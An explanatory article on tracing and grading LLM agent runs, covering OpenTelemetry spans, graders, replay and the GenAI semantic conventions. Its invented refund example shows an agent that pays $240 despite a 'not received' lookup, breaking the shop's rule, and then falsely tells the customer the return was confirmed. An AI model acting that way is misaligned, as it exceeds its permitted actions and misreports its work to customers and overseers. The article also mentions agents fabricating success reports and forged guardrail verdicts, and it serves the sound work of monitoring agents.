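# Recording and grading the behaviour of LLM agents

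## Agent runs, traces and graders

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained to generate text, to choose actions, and carries them out through other software. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, search documents and operate web browsers. People can judge whether an agent did its job by examining the record of what happened during the run and the state it left behind, such as the rows in a database. Engineers who run ordinary software have long collected such records, a practice they call observability, while scoring comes from people who test language models. Evaluating agents combines both practices because the reliability of a score often depends on the quality of the record.

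### How a run proceeds

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final answer. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the agent as a program that runs in a loop, in which a model decides at each pass what to do next. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and feeds back the results.

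The harness first assembles an input from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. It sends this input to the model in the first model call. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, for example against an order database or a payment service. The harness adds what the environment returns, called the observation, to the input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit on time or cost. Many models also write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before an action or an answer.

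Nobody knows the length of this loop beforehand, and the same request can lead to a different sequence of steps the next time. Steinder and Franke conclude that engineers cannot count on reproducing an agent's failure by running it again with the same input. Any information the harness did not record during the run may therefore be lost permanently.

A score also belongs to the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, points out. A harness that drops half of a tool's result can make a good model look careless. (Anthropic's own words for a run and its record are "trial" and "transcript", and readers will meet both elsewhere.)

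### The refund run

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds under one rule: the agent may refund an order only if the return has arrived. A customer asks for a refund on a $240 order. The shop and the run are invented, though refunds are a fairly common example in this field.

| Step | What happens | Technical result |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model receives the rule and the customer's request, and requests a lookup of the return | Completed |
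| Tool call | The harness queries the returns database; the observation is "not received" | Completed |
| Model call | The model generates reasoning to the effect that the return is confirmed, and requests a refund of 240 dollars | Completed |
| Tool call | The payment service pays 240 dollars to the customer | Completed |
| Model call | The model produces the final answer: the return was confirmed and the money is on its way | Completed |

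The agent broke the shop's only rule, even though the observation that should have stopped it was already in its input. The model generated the opposite of what it had just received. It may have misread the result, or it may have produced a justification for a payment it was going to request anyway. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Programs emit data about their own operation, which engineers call telemetry. Most of it consists of logs, metrics and traces. A log is a series of timestamped entries, each noting something that happened, such as "refund paid, 14:02:11". OpenTelemetry's *Data sources* defines a metric as a measurement about a service, captured at runtime, such as the number of refunds in the past hour. A trace is the structured record of one request as it passes through a system. For an agent, a trace records one run.

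A trace consists of spans. A span is one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, with a start, an end and a pointer to its parent, the step that gave rise to it. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives a simple example of three small records that share a trace identifier. One has no parent, which marks it as the root, the span for the whole operation. The other two have the root as their parent. A program can rebuild the whole tree from these pointers, even when the records come from different machines. The refund run would give six spans, a root for the run and one child for each of the table's five rows.

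A span can have two kinds of detail, attributes and events. An attribute is a named value, such as the model's name or the amount of the refund. An event is a timestamped record of something that happened, and it can be attached to a span. OpenTelemetry suggests using an event if the exact moment matters and an attribute otherwise. The 240 dollars would be an attribute of the payment span. If the payment service had stalled and the harness had tried again, it would make sense to record the second attempt as an event.

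A span is much like a log entry, and OpenTelemetry's documentation describes traces as structured logs with context and hierarchy added. In a busy shop's log, the lookup and the payment might be thousands of lines apart, with other customers' orders in between, but a trace links both to one run and puts them in order.

The details that matter in a trace are different for agents than for conventional software. In conventional software, fixed interfaces largely determine what passes between services, so an engineer can learn a lot from the path a request took and how long each step lasted. In an agent, the model generates much of that content anew at every step. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, therefore counts the inputs and outputs of each step as essential trace data.

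The vocabulary above comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software emits telemetry. It was formed in 2019, when two overlapping tracing projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged with the help of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). According to CNCF (2026), the merger ended a split in the community and let organisations change their analysis tools without rewriting the code that emits the data. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) reports that the project set up a working group on generative AI in April 2024, which started with calls to models and later took on agents and their tools. On 21 May 2026, CNCF announced OpenTelemetry's graduation, its mark of readiness for widespread production use. Graduation applies to the project as a whole, but the conventions for generative AI still had the status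 "Development" that month, and their names may still change.

### Why every step can succeed and the run still fail

In OpenTelemetry, each span has one of three statuses. "Error" means that the operation failed in some way. "Unset", the default, means that it finished without an error. "Ok" means that a developer has explicitly marked it as successful. All six spans of the refund run would normally be "Unset", and this would be correct, because the database answered the query, the model returned text, and the payment service moved the money as instructed. None of these components was designed to compare the payment with the lookup.

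Steinder and Franke write that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence," referring to the web's standard code for a successful request. The automatic health checks that cloud platforms use have the same limitation, since they detect whether a service responds but not whether the response is correct.

Wang and colleagues give two examples of agent failures that may not produce an error. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one. Every tool call can still return a success code, because the fault is in the order of the calls. In the second, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and its path through the system looks entirely normal.

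Conventional telemetry is still useful here, as a refund example in the same survey shows. One agent passes on a field named "reason" where the refund service requires "refund_reason_code". The service rejects the request with an error code, and the log shows the mismatch a few lines before the error. Ordinary software detects interface errors like this one, but it detects a broken rule only if someone has written a check for that rule.

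The agent's closing message does not fill the gap. Operating systems treat a program's status report as truthful, but Steinder and Franke argue that this assumption fails for agents, which can fabricate reports of success. The refund run's final answer is false, whether or not the agent fabricated it, and the customer has no reason to complain.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader is a program, language model or person that assigns a score to a run. It can examine the trace, the state of the environment after the run, or both.

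An end-state check is a program that inspects the environment after the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that it has booked a flight, and the check looks for the reservation in the database. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, and the wording of the agent's messages doesn't affect the result. But they test only what they are written to test, so a shop that checked only whether the refund was paid would give the refund run full marks. Anthropic's guide includes a sample refund task whose state check looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, alongside other graders for the conversation and the tool calls.

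One fix is to have the check compare the refund with the return and fail any run that paid before the goods arrived, but this is reliable only if the check runs straight away. If the parcel arrives the next morning and the check runs at noon, the database shows a return received and a refund paid, so the run passes again. Telling a justified payment from one that happened to turn out right requires a record of when each event happened and what information the agent had when it paid.

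Wang and colleagues built 32 small tasks, including order processing, ran each three times, and corrupted one decision in 72 of the 96 runs. After some wrong actions, a later correction could fix the order but could not change the fact that the agent had altered the wrong one. When a repair step was used only after a failed final evaluation, the end result was right in 99.0 percent of runs, but only 50.0 percent avoided an unsafe operation. A grader that checked only end results would therefore have wrongly passed about half of the runs. The researchers planted the faults themselves and used a single model, so the figures don't indicate how often this happens in practice.

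An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader. It receives some or all of the trace with a set of written criteria, and returns a score. It can assess things that a database query can't, such as whether the agent explained the decision clearly, and it can in principle detect that "not received" and "confirmed" are inconsistent. It costs more than a simple program, can give different scores to the same run, and needs calibration against human graders. A judge that receives only the final answer of the refund run would see a courteous message and have no reason to mark it down.

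A person can grade instead of an LLM judge, and usually knows the business better. Anthropic treats expert human grading as the gold standard but recommends it mainly for calibrating LLM judges, because it is slow and expensive.

Graders can also fail runs that arguably deserve to pass. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that benefited the simulated customer. Anthropic calls this the better solution. An airline might disagree, which suggests that part of the difficulty in grading is deciding what the agent was supposed to do.

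### Prepared tasks and live traffic

In testing, the agent works on prepared tasks with defined inputs and success criteria. The tester put the return's row in the database, so they know the return has not arrived. They can reset the environment, run the task twenty times and count the refunds without moving real money.

Anthropic's comparison of methods lists showing how agents actually perform among the advantages of production monitoring, and lists among its drawbacks that it "lacks ground truth for grading". The shop can observe exactly what its agent did for a real customer, but it has no record of what the agent should have done. This is a bigger problem for some questions than others. The shop can check a rule about returns and refunds by comparing database rows, which works almost as well on live orders as in a test. It is harder to check whether the agent was right to make an exception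 for a customer with a damaged parcel. Also, a grader that runs after the fact finds a bad refund only after the shop has paid it.

### Four separate decisions

A team can decide separately what to record, how to encode it, what to store, and what to show a grader, but discussions of agent records often conflate these decisions.

A harness with content capture turned on records the text of prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results, as well as timings and counts. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that content capture is normally off because the content may be sensitive, and that by default the telemetry includes data such as model names, durations and the number of tokens (the units in which models process text). With these default settings, a trace of the refund run would show a lookup followed by a payment, but it would not contain "not received" or the 240 dollars,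 so no grader could find the fault in it.

Encoding is the form a recorded fact takes. Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for spans, events and attributes that let different tools read the same trace. Bad encoding can hide a fact that the harness recorded. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that mismatched attribute names produce zeros in dashboards without any error message.

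Stored prompts may contain a customer's name and complaint. A team can keep the full text in a separate store, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and leave only a reference on the span. Greptime, which sells a database for such data, notes that the conventions recommend this for sensitive or bulky content.

Each grader or other reader can be shown a different part of the record. The shop might keep the agent's reasoning but withhold it from an LLM judge, because a confident sentence about a confirmed return could sway the score. Recording the reasoning is still useful, because an investigator who asks a month later why the payment went out will want that sentence, and can read it only if the harness captured it and nobody has since deleted it.

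## What the record of an agent run should contain

People use the record of an agent run to grade the run, find the step that went wrong, and reproduce the run. A record that is good enough for one use can be useless for another. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave five language models traces of simulated runs, some of them faulty, and varied which fields the traces contained. When the traces contained only generic fields, such as the identity, order and status of the steps, the models still picked out nearly all the faulty runs but identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5 percent of cases.

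Faulty runs were easy to detect in that study because each one ended with a failed check, which the trace recorded as an error. The refund run produced no such error, so even a grader needs to see the content of the steps.

### Two ways to reproduce a run

*Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from a tool that now returns a different result. If the parcel has since arrived, rerunning the refund run live will end in a proper refund, and the investigator will learn nothing about the fault.

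A controlled replay uses a frozen environment or recorded responses. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each request, looks it up in the log, and returns the recorded response without calling the model. The model therefore doesn't have to behave the same way twice. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the requirements for controlled replay. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the harness's own steps must be deterministic. The log must contain every model response, tool observation, external input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay software must also check each request before it returns a recorded result.

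An investigator may also want to change something, such as the wording of the refund rule. The agent may then make a call for which the log has no response, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such calls. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead goes back to a chosen model call, sends the recorded messages again, and runs everything after that point live.

### Versions and settings

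To reproduce a run, an engineer needs to know the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions and the harness version. Without these details, nobody can tell which configuration produced a score.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three such details changed in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, so the model reasoned less before answering. It then shipped a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from the model's input, and later added a length limit to the system prompt. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A record containing only the model's name would not have shown any of these changes.

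Recording the model's name needs some care, since a provider may serve a different model under the name the harness requested. Zhu and Pu excluded one model from their study because the identity it returned varied between requests. Hagar's software for agent experiments, described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records both the identifier requested and the one the provider reports. The software also logs any instruction files and extensions that a session loads, as these can change an agent's behaviour while every version number stays the same.

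Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks its next words. The best known is temperature, and at 0 the model should always pick the likeliest option. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends recording both the settings the experimenter requested and those the harness actually sent. A live rerun needs these settings, but they don't guarantee the same output. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests, and some current models may not accept a temperature at all. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a hosted model diagnose the same traces twice at temperature 0, and its first-choice diagnosis differed in 48 percent of cases. An exact replay therefore needs the stored output as well as the settings.

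### Inputs, actions and their effects

Diagnosis depends heavily on having the exact input the model received. A conversation history is a poor substitute, because the harness may add instructions, drop old messages or reformat a tool's result. Hagar logs both the context the harness assembles before each call and the final request it sends to the provider.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaving out inputs affects the diagnosis of failures, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An automated investigator found the decisive step in 30 percent of runs with the full trace and in 19 percent without the inputs. In the refund run, the shop could check whether the input to the second model call included "not received". If it did, the model contradicted it, and the shop would fix the model or its instructions. Otherwise, the harness never passed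 it on, and the shop would fix the harness.

The model's output matters for all three uses, especially the choice it contains. When Zhu and Pu removed the field that named the record an agent had selected, none of the five models could find the origin of any fault. Their simulator wrote that choice into a separate field, which real harnesses may not have. The closest equivalent is usually the tool call the model requested, with its arguments.

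The record should contain the full arguments, results and errors of tool calls. A grader needs them to compare the lookup of the return's status with the payment, and a replay needs them to supply a result when the agent looks up that status.

A tool's result may also differ from what the tool changed. For example, a payment service could return "paid" when it has only queued the transfer for the next day. *AgentRewind* therefore links each tool call to snapshots of the agent's working files from before and after the call. For the shop, the equivalent would be timestamped copies of the affected database rows from before and after the payment. With these copies, an end-state check that runs late can still grade the state the agent left, and a replay can start from the right state.

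### Memory, approvals and delegation

Some agents keep notes between runs, which developers call memory. Hagar logs how the harness selects a memory, renders it as text, inserts it into the input and later modifies it. Without this information, an investigator may find a sentence in the model's input and not know where it came from, and can't reproduce the run if the memory has since changed.

A guardrail is a check that can block an agent's step. Zhang and colleagues forced guardrails to return "pass" for requests they should have blocked, and the models that read the traces almost never detected the forgery, because a forged pass looks the same as a real one. The record should therefore include not only the verdict but also the request the guardrail examined and the version of the rule it applied, so that a reader can repeat the judgement.

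For each human approval, the record should also show who approved the action, when, and what information they had. An employee who saw only "Refund $240?" made a different decision from one who could also see "not received". Without this information, a grader can't determine whether the refund was properly authorised.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, often called a sub-agent. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) record the sending and the receipt of each message as separate spans, with the sender, the recipient and a message identifier, so an investigator can tell whether a message was lost. Without these details, the investigator may blame the agent that acted on a bad message instead of the one that wrote it. The intended recipient is also worth recording,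 because a trace of a misdirected task can otherwise look normal.

### Timing, token counts and stop reasons

A grader needs timestamps when a rule depends on the order of events, as the shop's does. Durations help diagnose slow runs. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, and runs took 59 seconds longer on average. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, which suggests that a few runs took a much longer path. An investigator would need the timing of each step to find where the extra time went.

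Token counts show whether an input was close to the model's limit. The stop reason shows whether the model finished or hit its output limit. One of the models Zhang and colleagues used to diagnose traces gave no usable answer in 33 percent of cases, because it ran out of output tokens while still reasoning. Without the stop reason, a developer might mistake this for a formatting problem and spend a long time trying to fix it.

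### AgentTrace and other schemas

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) divides the record into three parts, called surfaces. The operational surface covers calls to the agent program's own methods, with their status and duration. The cognitive surface covers the model's prompts, answers and reasoning. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems such as databases and web services. Every event has the same envelope, which holds a unique identifier, the surface, the trace and span identifiers, the time, and a body whose fields depend on the surface.

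AgentTrace wraps the agent's public methods, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. When the agent calls a method, the wrapper logs a start event with a summary of the arguments and runs the method. It then logs either a completion event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event. If the output contains a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper logs that section separately and returns the answer without it.

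In the refund run, the payment could produce operational events for the method call and a contextual event for the request to the payment service. The reasoning about a confirmed return would be a cognitive event if the model's output marked it as reasoning. The trace identifier connects all these events.

AgentTrace's main weakness is that it stores summaries of arguments and results, and excerpts of reasoning. A summary of the lookup might give only the result's type and the call's duration, which wouldn't help a grader looking for "not received". AlSayyad and colleagues describe its design and implementation but don't test whether anyone can diagnose failures from the logs.

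Four other 2026 papers, on fault diagnosis and fault injection (deliberately causing faults to study their effects), use different fields:

| Schema | Content of steps | Memory | Guardrails | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlSayyad and colleagues | Summaries and excerpts | Reads and writes to outside stores | No separate field | No separate field |
| Zhu and Pu | Inputs, outputs and the selected record | Operations, versions and links to source events | Separate component type | Separate component type, with dependency links |
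| Chen and colleagues | Complete inputs and outputs | No separate field | No separate field | Agent's identity at each step; messages in the input |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, after filtering | Separate span type | Separate spans | Separate spans |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | Previews and hashes | No separate field | No separate field | Sender, recipient, channel and message identifier |

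Much of the difference between the five schemas comes from their purposes. Seyedghorban and colleagues compare a normal run with one in which they injected a fault, and a pair of hashes is enough to show that a message changed, though not how. Chen and colleagues also keep the system's configuration, code and design documents with each trace. When they removed this information, the automated investigator found the decisive step 23 percent of the time, down from 30 percent. None of the five schemas lists a separate field for human approval, so the shop would have to add one.

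### Where a complete-looking record falls short

**Shortened history.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness has to delete or summarise some of the text. Age is a poor guide to what it can safely remove. Steinder and Franke point out that a fact from step 1 may be critical at step 19.

Suppose the shop's harness had shortened "return not received" to "return status checked". The conversation log would still contain the original result, so an investigator might blame the model for ignoring text it no longer had. In the Claude Code bug, the software similarly dropped earlier reasoning turn after turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause. A harness should save each request as sent, along with the text of any summary and pointers to the entries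 the summary replaced.

Splitting the record into several files causes a similar problem. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, supports the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), a shared file format for agent runs. Arize, a monitoring company, explains that Harbor starts a new file when the context window fills, and that Arize's converter merges these files. A grader that received only the last file could miss the lookup. NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Step* lists an ATIF field that marks a step as copied context, so that a reader can avoid counting it twice.

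The record should have a separate entry for each attempt at a call, with its arguments, its result and whether the harness or the model started it. If a payment service times out, for example, the harness may resend the request without calling the model. The customer may then receive two payments, although the model receives only one result. Without this information, calls repeated automatically are also easy to mistake for an agent stuck in a loop. Zhang and colleagues look for at least three identical calls as the sign of a loop, but one of their traces contained 1,591 identical calls that the agent framework had made to check for new events.

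Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, within a single model call. A wrapper around the harness's own tool calls will miss these. The harness can only save the provider's entire response, including any searches and results the provider reports, and mark those steps as run by the provider. A replay can still return the whole response, but an investigator can't change one search result and continue from there. If the provider withholds the results, a grader can't check whether the answer follows from them.

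**Parallel sub-agents.** If one sub-agent checks the return while another prepares the payment, the order in which they finish can determine the outcome. This is why *Repair or Resample?* includes scheduling decisions among the things to capture. Timestamps help, but clocks on different machines can disagree, so it is safer to record which results the parent agent had received when it requested the payment. The record also has to link each sub-agent to the call that started it. Arize's converter places a sub-agent's spans under the matching tool call, but if it can't find one, it attaches them to a more general step or to the root. The tree then looks complete but doesn't show which request led to which work.

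**Stale memory.** Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that retrieves an outdated memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. In the shop, an earlier run might have saved the note "loyalty members get refunds before the return arrives" during a promotion that has since ended. An investigator starting from the bad payment would need to find the note, the run that saved it and the date the promotion ended.

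*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence behind agents' actions, recommends recording when the agent created or updated a memory, what evidence supported it, and whether later observations replaced it. The record of each retrieval should include the query, the retrieved items, their sources and relevance, and links to the actions that followed. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated memories, points out that relevance alone can be misleading because a stale note may still match the query very well. The harness should keep old versions of each note, because an investigator needs to see the note as it was when the agent used it.

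Evidence that an agent had newer information doesn't show that the agent used it. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memory based on 400 scenarios, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the update. A diagnostic record therefore needs the old note, the correction and the action that followed.

The links to later actions are harder to record than the survey's list suggests. A harness can record which memories it put in the input, but not which of them influenced the model. Hagar tested for influence by comparing answers to the same election questions with and without a one-sentence memory. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, though a log would list both notes as delivered to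 the model.

### Provenance and freshness

Steinder and Franke object that OpenTelemetry spans don't capture where an agent's conclusions came from or how fresh its memories were. They want a platform to trace every output back through the reasoning, tool calls and memories behind it.

Freshness seems fairly easy to add if the memory store keeps dates and sources, because the harness can attach them to the span as attributes. The provenance of reasoning is harder to record. The harness can record what the model received and what it generated, but not which parts of the input produced the output. A link from "not received" to the payment would show only that the model had the information. The model's written reasoning may help show which information it used, if that reasoning is faithful.

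The results from Zhu and Pu are better evidence against recording too little than against spans themselves. Models could hardly ever locate a fault from what Zhu and Pu call an OpenTelemetry-compatible view, but they built that view from a conservative set of generic fields and left out the agent's choice and its sources. OpenTelemetry spans can have additional attributes.

### Two records of the refund run

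A grader needs fairly little to conclude that the agent broke the shop's rule:

- the refund rule in force at the time
- the order number in both tool calls, to confirm that they concern the same order
- the result of the lookup, "not received", and its time
- the payment's arguments and result, including the 240 dollars, and its time
- the return and refund rows in the database immediately after the run
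- the final answer, if the grade also covers what the agent told the customer
- an identifier for the agent's configuration, so that the shop knows what it has graded

This list contains no reasoning, because the agent broke the rule whatever its reasoning was. To find out why, an investigator needs all of the above and more:

- the complete request for each of the three model calls, including the system prompt, tool definitions and any summarised history
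- each complete response, with its reasoning, requested tool call and stop reason
- the requested and reported model identifiers, the harness version, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings
- the raw response from the returns database, in case the harness changed it before passing it on
- every attempt at the payment, including automatic retries
- any memories in the input, with their dates, sources and earlier versions
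- any guardrail decision or human approval, or an explicit entry that there was none, since a blank field could also mean that nobody recorded it
- parent links, durations and token counts for every step
- links to any sub-agents, with the messages they exchanged

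## The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define shared names for much of what an agent's record should contain, and nearly all of them begin with `gen_ai`. Instrumentation, the code that emits spans under these names, can be part of the harness or a separate library that wraps a provider's software.

Shared names are a different thing from a shared format. OpenTelemetry also defines a protocol, OTLP, for sending telemetry from one program to another, and almost any data can travel over it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry and still disagree about what a model call means. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic.)

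### Spans for each kind of step

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies the kind of step a span covers. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's registry of attributes, lists nine standard values. These matter most for agents:

| Operation | What the span covers | Main attributes, after the prefix `gen_ai.` |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One model call | `provider.name`, `request.model`, `response.model`, `response.finish_reasons`, `usage.input_tokens`, `usage.output_tokens` |
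| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent or sub-agent | `agent.name`, `agent.id`, `agent.version`, `conversation.id` |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | `tool.name`, `tool.call.id`, `tool.call.arguments`, `tool.call.result` |
| `retrieval` | One search for documents | `data_source.id`, `retrieval.query.text`, `retrieval.documents` |
| `invoke_workflow` | A predefined sequence of steps | `workflow.name` |

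The remaining values cover creating an agent, producing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and generating content in two other ways.

A model-call span has separate attributes for the model the harness requested and the model that produced the response. The provider's name is less reliable because many hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so instrumentation may record `openai` when the response came from another company's model. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests reading the provider's name together with the model names and the server's address.

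OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns an agent span the kind `INTERNAL` if the agent runs in the same process as its caller and `CLIENT` if it runs on a remote service. The shop's agent runs inside its own harness, so its span is `INTERNAL`.

Workflow and agent spans can overlap in practice, since a fixed workflow can include an agent as one of its steps.

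Each document in a retrieval span should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. This minimum doesn't include a date, so the shop would have to add one to catch the stale note about loyalty members.

### Requirement levels

The conventions assign each attribute one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must always record required attributes, and conditionally required ones when their conditions hold. It should record recommended attributes by default, and it records opt-in attributes only if the user asks for them.

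OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives these levels for a model call, among others:

| Level | Attributes of a model-call span |
|---|---|
| Required | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| Conditionally required | `gen_ai.request.model`, if available; `gen_ai.conversation.id`, if available; `gen_ai.request.seed`, if the request includes one; `error.type`, if the call failed |
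| Recommended | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, the token counts, and sampling settings such as `gen_ai.request.temperature` |
| Opt-in | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |

Only two attributes are always required, and both would probably have the same value in every model call the shop makes. Everything a grader needs to read is opt-in. Tool calls are broadly similar. According to Greptime, instrumentation records their arguments and results only if privacy policies permit it. A trace can therefore fully conform to the conventions and still be useless for grading the refund run.

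### Messages and their parts

When content capture is on, a model-call span has separate lists of input and output messages. Each message has a role, which identifies its source (the user, the model or a tool), and a list of typed parts. A `text` part contains ordinary text. A `tool_call` part contains the name of the tool the model requested and the arguments, and a `tool_call_response` part contains the tool's result. A `reasoning` part contains reasoning the model generated before it acted.

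The second model call of the refund run would have this output message:

```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "parts": [
    {
      "type": "reasoning",
      "content": "The return is confirmed, so the refund can go ahead."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_call",
      "id": "call_02",
      "name": "pay_refund",
      "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 240, "currency": "USD" }
    }
  ],
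  "finish_reason": "tool_calls"
}
```

Because the parts have types, a program can remove the reasoning before a grader reads the message and leave the tool call intact.

The identifier `call_02` appears in the model's request, on the span for the tool call, and in the result that the harness adds to the next model call's input. The lookup has its own identifier, `call_01`, and its result appears twice, once as `gen_ai.tool.call.result` on the tool's span and once as a message part in the second model call. An investigator can compare these two copies to determine whether the harness or the model was at fault, using only standard attributes.

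OpenTelemetry requires instrumentation to list the input messages in the order the model received them, but allows it to offer users a way to filter or truncate them. If the shop's instrumentation cuts long messages, the words "not received" may be missing from the trace only because the copy there is shorter than the original. The shop should therefore record any truncation.

The location of the refund rule also varies. If the provider accepts standing instructions separately from the conversation, the rule belongs in `gen_ai.system_instructions`. Otherwise it belongs among the input messages. A grader that checks only one of these places could conclude that the agent never received the rule.

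Recording the full list of input messages makes traces large. Each model call receives the whole conversation so far, so a run with 50 model calls can store the customer's first message 50 times. The repetition is wasteful, but it preserves the exact input at each step, so readers can see whether the harness dropped anything along the way.

### Counting tokens

The attribute `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` records the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. These tokens should also be included in `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, so adding the two numbers would count the reasoning twice. A provider can report this count without returning the reasoning itself, so a trace may show that the model reasoned at length but contain none of the text.

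Providers often keep a copy of a long prompt, called a cache, so that they don't have to process it again. The input token total should include tokens read from the cache and tokens written to it, but some providers report these separately, and the instrumentation then has to add them up. Greptime reports that Anthropic's counting differs enough from OpenAI's that the conventions include a guide to it.

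The conventions also define metrics. The two most used measure the duration and token use of model operations. If a provider reports both the tokens it used and the tokens it billed, instrumentation should report the billed number in the token metric. That number is useful for tracking costs, but less useful for checking how close an input came to the context window's limit, because it can differ from the number of tokens used. If instrumentation can't obtain a count efficiently, it should omit the count rather than guess.

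### The refund run as six spans

The tree below shows the whole refund run. The attribute names are real, but the values, provider and model are invented. An asterisk marks content that the harness records only when content capture is on. The tree omits the operation, provider and model attributes from the second and third model calls because they are the same as in the first.

```text
invoke_agent refund-agent            INTERNAL   14:02:03 to 14:02:13
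│     gen_ai.operation.name                = invoke_agent
│     gen_ai.provider.name                 = example_ai
│     gen_ai.agent.name                    = refund-agent
│     gen_ai.agent.version                 = 3.2.0
│     gen_ai.conversation.id               = conv_5512
│
├── chat example-model               CLIENT     14:02:03 to 14:02:05
│     gen_ai.operation.name                = chat
│     gen_ai.provider.name                 = example_ai
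│     gen_ai.request.model                 = example-model
│     gen_ai.response.model                = example-model-2026-08
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens            = 620
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens           = 38
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons       = ["tool_calls"]
│   * gen_ai.system_instructions           = the refund rule
│   * gen_ai.input.messages                = the customer's request
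│   * gen_ai.output.messages               = request for lookup_return
│
├── execute_tool lookup_return       INTERNAL   14:02:05 to 14:02:06
│     gen_ai.operation.name                = execute_tool
│     gen_ai.tool.name                     = lookup_return
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id                  = call_01
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments           = {"order_id": "A-1182"}
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.result              = {"status": "not received"}
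│
├── chat example-model               CLIENT     14:02:06 to 14:02:10
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens            = 680
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens           = 96
│     gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens = 52
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons       = ["tool_calls"]
│   * gen_ai.input.messages                = 3 messages, the last with
│                                            "not received"
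│   * gen_ai.output.messages               = reasoning, then a request
│                                            for pay_refund
│
├── execute_tool pay_refund          INTERNAL   14:02:10 to 14:02:11
│     gen_ai.operation.name                = execute_tool
│     gen_ai.tool.name                     = pay_refund
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id                  = call_02
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments           = {"order_id": "A-1182",
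│                                             "amount": 240,
│                                             "currency": "USD"}
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.result              = {"status": "paid"}
│
└── chat example-model               CLIENT     14:02:11 to 14:02:13
      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens            = 794
      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens           = 44
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons       = ["stop"]
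    * gen_ai.input.messages                = 5 messages
    * gen_ai.output.messages               = "Your return was confirmed

and the money is on its way."
```

A short program can use the marked lines to find the fault. For each `pay_refund` span, it searches the same trace for the latest earlier `lookup_return` span with the same order number, and fails the run unless the result was "received". It doesn't need to read the reasoning or the final answer.

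All five child spans have the agent span as their parent, so the tree shows the order of the steps but not their causes. The tree doesn't link the second model call to the payment it requested. The shared identifier `call_02` does, but only for readers who can see the model's output, and recording that output is opt-in.

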